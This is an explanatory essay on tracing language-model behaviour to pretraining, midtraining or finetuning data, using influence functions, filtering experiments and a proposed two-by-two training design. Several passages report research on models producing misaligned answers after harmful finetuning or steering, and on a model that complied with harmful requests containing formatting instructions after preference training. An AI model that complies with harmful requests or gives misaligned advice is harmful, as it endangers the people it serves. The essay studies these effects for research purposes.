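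The split also depends on how the developer divides the training data into sources. Suppose the river texts consist of encyclopedia articles and travel guides, and either kind alone is enough to teach the model about the Tagus. If the developer counts them separately, there are three sources and six possible orders. The Shapley value is 55 points for the distance statements and 12.5 for each kind of river text. Pretraining's total falls from 37.5 points to 25, although the models and their success rates do not change.

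### Sources that can replace each other

Removing one source at a time can also miss its contribution when another source contains the same information, as with the encyclopedia articles and travel guides. If the developer removes only the articles, the model learns about the Tagus from the guides and still scores 80%. Removing only the guides makes no difference either. Each therefore has a leave-one-out effect of zero, even though removing both lowers the score by 75 points.

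Two stages of training can be redundant in the same way. *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for attribution methods, describes finetuning models on a mixture of true facts and deliberately false ones. Models with 1 billion parameters became better at giving the true facts, but Llama 3.1 8B did not, probably because it had already learned many of them in pretraining. It did start giving the false answers much more often, so it was still learning from the finetuning data. Removing the true facts from that data would probably have changed little, but this would not show that models could not learn those facts from it.

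### Scores on different scales

Attribution scores have these problems too, and comparing scores between stages adds another. An ordinary influence function uses one loss and one curvature matrix, but a finetuned model has gone through at least two training stages, each with its own loss and curvature. *Multi-Stage Influence Function* (Chen, Si and colleagues, 2020) extends the method to trace a finetuned model's predictions back to pretraining examples. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to language models in which finetuning changes all the weights.

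They assume that finetuning keeps the weights close to the pretrained ones, θ<sub>pt</sub>, and express this as a penalty on distance:

θ<sub>ft</sub> = argmin<sub>θ</sub> [*L*<sub>ft</sub>(θ) + (α/2)‖θ − θ<sub>pt</sub>‖²]

The score of a pretraining text *z* for a query *q* is then:

*I*(*z*, *q*) = ∇*L*(*q*, θ<sub>ft</sub>)<sup>T</sup> (*H*<sub>ft</sub> + α*I*)<sup>−1</sup> *H*<sub>pt</sub><sup>−1</sup> ∇*L*<sub>pt</sub>(*z*, θ<sub>pt</sub>)

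Read from right to left, the expression starts with the text's gradient and the pretraining curvature *H*<sub>pt</sub>, which determine how the text affected the pretrained weights. The finetuning curvature *H*<sub>ft</sub> determines how much of that effect remains after finetuning, and the query's gradient converts what remains into a change in loss.

A full derivation also multiplies this score by α and divides it by the number of pretraining texts. Bao and colleagues can leave out both constants because they only rank pretraining texts against each other, but comparing pretraining texts with finetuning examples would require them. The model's developers finetuned it without the penalty, and the researchers chose α afterwards, so its value does not come from the training run.

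The choice of α could decide the result. In a direction where the finetuning loss has a curvature of 0.01, a fraction α/(0.01 + α) of a pretraining change survives finetuning. This fraction is about 1% if α is 0.0001 and 50% if α is 0.01. The credit assigned to pretraining could therefore grow about fiftyfold without any change to the model.

Even rankings within pretraining were unreliable. In a test with BLOOMZ-560m, a small open model, the two-stage score was better than the ordinary score at finding texts that stated a fact when damping was light, but Bao and colleagues describe the best results as far from perfect. They also asked another model where fortune cookies come from, and it wrongly answered China. The highest-scoring Wikipedia article contradicted that answer, stating that the cookies are not a tradition in China and describing a similar cookie from Kyoto. The article's relevance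 is weak evidence for the score, because the researchers had first narrowed the search to articles similar in meaning to the question.

*Who Gets Credit or Blame?* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2025) scores whole training stages instead of single texts. It defines a stage's effect as the difference between how the model behaves and how it would have behaved without that stage's updates. It estimates this by adding up the effects of the stage's updates, using a form of unrolled differentiation that accounts for the learning rate in each stage. In tests on image and text classifiers trained in three stages, the correlation between these estimates and the results of actual retraining ranged from 0.55 to 0.98.

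Adding up the separate effects of pretraining and finetuning can give the wrong total, as it can with groups of examples. In the Q17 example, removing the distance statements causes a drop of 80 points, removing the river texts causes a drop of 75, and removing both causes a drop of 80, so no additive estimate can match all three.

Zhang and colleagues also derive an upper limit on the error. This limit grows exponentially with the number of remaining training steps, so the guarantee is weakest for pretraining. Their tests did not compare a language model's pretraining with its finetuning. For Q17, skipping pretraining would be the wrong comparison anyway, because the model would lose English along with the fact about the Tagus.

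The effect of a single pretraining text may be too small to measure by the end of training. *Learned, Then Lost* (2026) describes pairs of pretraining runs that were bit-for-bit identical until step 200 of 9,536, when one run received a 194-token passage in a single row of a 256-row batch. The paper compares the runs at that step and again at the end of training, by which time the effect of the passage had decayed.

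### Documents from a proxy corpus

Researchers who don't have a model's pretraining corpus can search a similar open one, known as a proxy corpus. Vetter and colleagues did this to find out what kind of text emergent misalignment comes from. They finetuned four models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families on subtly harmful advice and on good advice about the same subjects. They then looked for directions that control misalignment, using the method that had found the "toxic persona" in GPT-4o. When they steered an aligned Gemma 3 27B model with one of these directions, up to 62% of its answers were misaligned, compared with at most 35% after harmful finetuning.

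The researchers then ran one million web documents from an open corpus through the models and ranked the documents by how strongly they activated each of 23 such directions. The highest-ranked documents included descriptions of fictional villains, accounts of domination and abuse, and sarcastic opinion pieces.

This ranking shows what the directions respond to, but not what created them. For example, a direction that represents Lisbon would respond to an article about Lisbon written after the model was trained. Vetter and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is correlational and that they don't know whether the models trained on any of the documents they retrieved.

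They also finetuned models on the retrieved documents. In 21 of 23 cases, training on a direction's top 1,000 documents made the direction more active. To test for misalignment, they finetuned on question-and-answer pairs made from documents for three of the directions, keeping the original human text as the answer. The highest misalignment rate in any run was 4.6% of answers, and another 32% of the answers in that run were incoherent.

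In another version, GPT-4o-mini wrote a new question and answer using each document only as inspiration. Training on these pairs made up to 10.4% of Gemma 3's answers misaligned, with fewer than 10% incoherent. With the same settings, pairs inspired by random documents made 4.0% misaligned. The content of the retrieved documents therefore contributed to the effect, but the human-written versions did not produce it cleanly.

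This isn't evidence against a pretraining source. A model that has already learned to answer questions may become incoherent when it trains on web pages as answers, whatever it learned from those pages earlier. The success of the synthetic pairs doesn't establish a pretraining source either, because it shows only what the content can do in finetuning. Vetter and colleagues say the direct test would be to filter or add such documents in pretraining or midtraining, which they could not afford.

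### Finetuning behaviours that filtering did not remove

In a 2026 post on the Alignment Forum, Rosser and Lee tried to remove behaviours by filtering finetuning data. They finetuned the midtrained 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model with LoRA on about 25,000 examples, a 1% sample of the dataset its developers had used. They then chose seven behaviours that were more common after the official finetuning, including bold formatting, presenting both sides of an issue, and telling users that their feelings are valid.

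They scored every finetuning example for its likely contribution to each behaviour, using EK-FAC, two methods based on activations, and a language model that read the examples. They then removed the highest-scoring 10% or 25% and finetuned again. For almost every behaviour, this reduced the behaviour no more than removing the same number of examples at random. Only about 0.2% of the examples combined "valid" with a word such as "feelings" or "concern", yet removing the top 10% did not make the model less likely to tell users their feelings were valid. The exception was refusing harmful requests, which filtering did reduce.

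A control experiment suggests that the methods can work. Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations, which made 18.7% of the model's answers misaligned. Removing 6,000 examples at random reduced this to 13.9%. Removing those chosen by the language model reduced it to zero, and removing those chosen by a probe (a classifier trained on activations) reduced it to 2.7%. Removing those chosen by EK-FAC reduced it only to 12.2%, although 71% of them were harmful. However, the control was much easier than the main experiment because half of the data came from one obviously different source.

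Several findings suggest that midtraining had already taught most of the behaviours:

- Finetuning on only programming problems also produced most of them, although refusal did not increase at all.
- The midtrained model often wandered off the question. When Rosser and Lee started its reasoning with "Okay," or counted only usable answers, its behaviour moved closer to the finetuned model's, and for some behaviours the gap disappeared.
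- Olmo 3's midtraining data include an earlier instruction dataset that its developers reused in the finetuning data.

On this account, the model had learned a whole assistant character before finetuning, and almost any finetuning on assistant-style answers could bring it out. Alternatively, each finetuning example may have taught the behaviours a little, so that no subset was essential. Rosser and Lee favour the first explanation but say it needs further tests.

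Rosser and Lee partly tested whether midtraining was a redundant source of the behaviours by starting from Olmo 3 before midtraining. After four times as much finetuning, this model showed mostly the same behaviours. Filtering worked somewhat better than before, especially for validating feelings, and training on only programming problems reproduced the full model's behaviour less closely. Both differences would be expected if midtraining had been a redundant source. But filtering still had less effect than Rosser and Lee had expected, so midtraining can't be the whole explanation. Their finetuned model was also a weak substitute for the official one, giving usable answers to 49% of the test questions, compared with 98%.

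Filtering worked much better on a behaviour that clearly arose in post-training. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) studied Olmo 2 7B before and after training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Before this training, the model refused harmful requests even when they included a formatting instruction, such as a word limit. Afterwards, it often complied with harmful requests that included such an instruction, though it still refused those that didn't.

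To find the cause, Xiao and Aranguri subtracted the activations for the earlier model's refusals from those for the later model's harmful answers and averaged the results. They compared the resulting direction with the difference between the preferred and rejected answers in each training pair. In many of the closest matches, the preferred answer complied with a harmful or explicit request and the rejected one refused. Removing the 30,000 closest matches from the roughly 378,000 pairs and retraining cut the harmful behaviour by 63%.

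Swapping the preferred and rejected answers in those pairs reduced the behaviour by 78%, but the swap added new information, as the rewriting in Luo and colleagues' tests did. Twenty language models had written the dataset's answers, and removing the data from the four worst reduced the behaviour by 84%.

The Goodfire result shows that these pairs caused much of the model's change from refusing to complying. It doesn't show that they taught the model how to write misinformation, which the model could have learned in pretraining. In the Olmo 3 experiments, refusal was likewise the behaviour that finetuning on programming problems failed to bring out. Filtering therefore seems to work best when one stage contains the only examples that could teach the behaviour. Validating feelings is a partial exception, because Rosser and Lee think finetuning taught it, but they could not remove it.

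### Facts available in only one language

Researchers can measure how much a later training stage depends on an earlier one by removing a fact from the later stage's data and leaving it in the earlier stage's. Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) did this with two languages in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*. They took a 572-million-parameter model pretrained on English and continued its pretraining on about 60 billion tokens, mostly Persian. They then tested it on 500 facts, such as where Albert Einstein died, by asking it to choose between the right answer and four similar ones.

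In one version of the training data, they removed every Persian sentence that mentioned the subject of any of these facts. If the model still knew in Persian where Einstein died, it had probably learned this from English. The main results were:

- When the model knew a fact in English, it chose the right Persian answer 39.9% of the time.
- When it did not know the fact in English, it was right 24.4% of the time.
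- The original English model, with no Persian training, was right in Persian 26.0% of the time, which Oji and colleagues use as the floor.

The continued training made some English knowledge available in Persian, though most of it did not transfer. If the difference between 39.9% and 24.4% arose only because some facts are easier to guess in both languages, the original English model should show a similar gap. Its figures were 27.5% and 24.1%.

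When Oji and colleagues removed only the sentences that contained both the subject and the answer, the model still had 48.9% accuracy in Persian on facts that it knew in English. They suspect that it had learned some of these facts from neighbouring sentences. They also checked that the drop in accuracy after removing the subjects was not simply due to having less training text. When they removed a similar amount of unrelated Persian text, overall Persian accuracy was 47.2%, compared with 46.6% for the full data and 32.4% without the subjects.

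Facts about subjects with fewer than 1,000 mentions in the English data hardly transferred, while those about subjects with between 100,000 and 10 million mentions transferred about half the time. So pretraining on a famous city might support transfer to a new name. However, the experiment differs from Q17 because removing every mention of Einstein in Persian also removed anything that could connect his Persian name with his English one. The finetuning data for Q17 contain no rivers, but they do provide a link to Lisbon. The low transfer rate therefore doesn't show that a model would fail to use earlier knowledge if it had such a link.

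The Persian models cover three of the four combinations in a two-by-two design. Accuracy was 46.6% with the facts in both languages, 32.4% with the facts only in English, and 35.0% for a model trained from scratch on the full Persian data with no English. The fourth would be a model trained from scratch on Persian data without the subjects of those facts. Without it, we can't calculate how much of the 46.6% depends on having both sources.

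### Text that helps without stating the answer

In the Q17 example, the pretraining source consisted of texts that place Lisbon on the Tagus. That definition may be too narrow, because texts that don't state a fact can also help a model learn it. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for this kind of indirect help in learning grammar. They trained models with 67 million parameters on about 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences and tested them on 15 grammatical phenomena. For each phenomenon, they ranked the training sentences with an influence function, excluded those that contained the phenomenon, and called the 60,000 highest-ranked remaining sentences indirect evidence.

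One phenomenon concerns which noun a reflexive such as "themselves" refers to when another noun comes between the two. The indirect evidence includes a simple sentence in which some television personalities "portray themselves". The reflexive matches the subject, but no other noun comes between them.

Dai and colleagues then retrained the models after removing the indirect evidence, and compared them with models retrained after removing random sentences of the same length and similar word frequency. Removing the indirect evidence lowered accuracy more for every phenomenon and all five starting points, with a median difference of about 12 percentage points. The effect was also specific, since removing the indirect evidence for one phenomenon lowered accuracy on the others by a median of only 0.3 points.

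At most 34% of the 60,000 most influential sentences contained the phenomenon. Counting only texts that state a fact or contain a construction could therefore miss most of what pretraining contributes.

Removing 2.5% of the grammar models' training sentences had a large effect, whereas removing 10% to 25% of Olmo 3's finetuning data mostly did not. One likely reason is that the grammar models started from random weights, so no earlier training could make up for the missing sentences. The tasks and methods also differ, and the largest drops were generally on phenomena the models had not learned well in the first place. Dai and colleagues warn that influence functions may miss groups of sentences that can replace each other, so their selection may be incomplete.

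### What each claim needs

Different claims about the source of an answer need different evidence, as the table shows for Q17.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Evidence that is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| "The link was learned in finetuning" | The model identifies Q17 as Lisbon after finetuning on the true distances, but not before finetuning or after finetuning on shuffled distances | A correct answer about the river from the finetuned model alone |
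| "The fact was known before" | The model can name Lisbon's river before finetuning, and the finetuning data don't supply the river | A failure to find the river's name in the finetuning data, if the model could have guessed it |
| "This document supplied it" | Success falls by more than chance when researchers retrain without the document, or without a group of interchangeable documents that includes it | A high attribution score, a matching text in a proxy corpus, or the fact that the document states the answer |
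| "This share is due to pretraining" | Success rates for all four combinations of sources, and a stated rule for dividing their joint effect | The loss from removing one source, or a ratio of scores from different stages |

For the third claim, evidence about a group of documents doesn't show which of them the model relied on. If either of two documents is enough, retraining can show that the model needs at least one of them, but not which one it used when both were present.

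### A two-by-two experiment for Q17

The most direct evidence for the last claim would come from training the four versions of the model. An experimenter could use a model with published data, code and checkpoints, such as Olmo 3. *Rewriting History* (2025) describes how to change the pretraining data by starting from a saved checkpoint, editing chosen documents in the batches that came after it, and repeating the training with everything else the same.

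But a checkpoint keeps whatever the model learned before the edits, and texts about Lisbon and the Tagus probably appear throughout pretraining, so removing them all would require repeating nearly the whole run. It would take less compute to use a fact that no earlier text contains, such as the location of the invented festival, the Night of Blue Lamps. The experimenter would continue pretraining from the same checkpoint twice, once with documents that place the festival in Lisbon and once with an equal amount of other text about Lisbon.

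The experimenters would then finetune one copy of each model on the true distances from Q17, and a second copy on the same distances shuffled among the known cities so that no location fits. The statements about other labels would stay the same, so every model would still learn what the distance statements mean. The experimenters would then ask about the festival both directly and through the new name.

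| Model | Which city is Q17? | Which festival does Lisbon host? | Which festival does Q17 host? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither source | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Festival documents only | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| True distances only | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| Both sources | Right | Right | Right, if the model combines them |

The first two questions help explain a failure on the third. A model with both sources might identify Q17 and know about the festival but fail to combine them, as models often do on two-step questions. If the model with only the festival documents often gives the right festival for Q17, asking it about a control label such as Q18 would show whether it gives that answer for any label.

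Let *r* be the success rate on the third question, with one subscript for the festival documents and one for the true distances (1 if the model had them, 0 if not). The joint effect is:

*r*<sub>11</sub> − *r*<sub>10</sub> − *r*<sub>01</sub> + *r*<sub>00</sub>

With the invented rates for the river, the joint effect is 80 − 0 − 5 + 0 = 75 points. Baines and colleagues calculated the same kind of effect for the cheese preferences.

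The experimenter would need several runs of each version because success can depend on the random seed. If the success rate has a standard deviation of σ between runs, and each version has *n* independent runs, the standard error of the joint effect is 2σ/√*n*. With σ = 10 points and four runs of each version, the standard error is 10 points, which would be small enough to detect a joint effect of 75 points but not one of 10.

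Treating midtraining as a third source would double the number of versions to eight. The experimenter should publish the success rate for every version along with any share they calculate, so that readers can divide the joint effect another way if they prefer.
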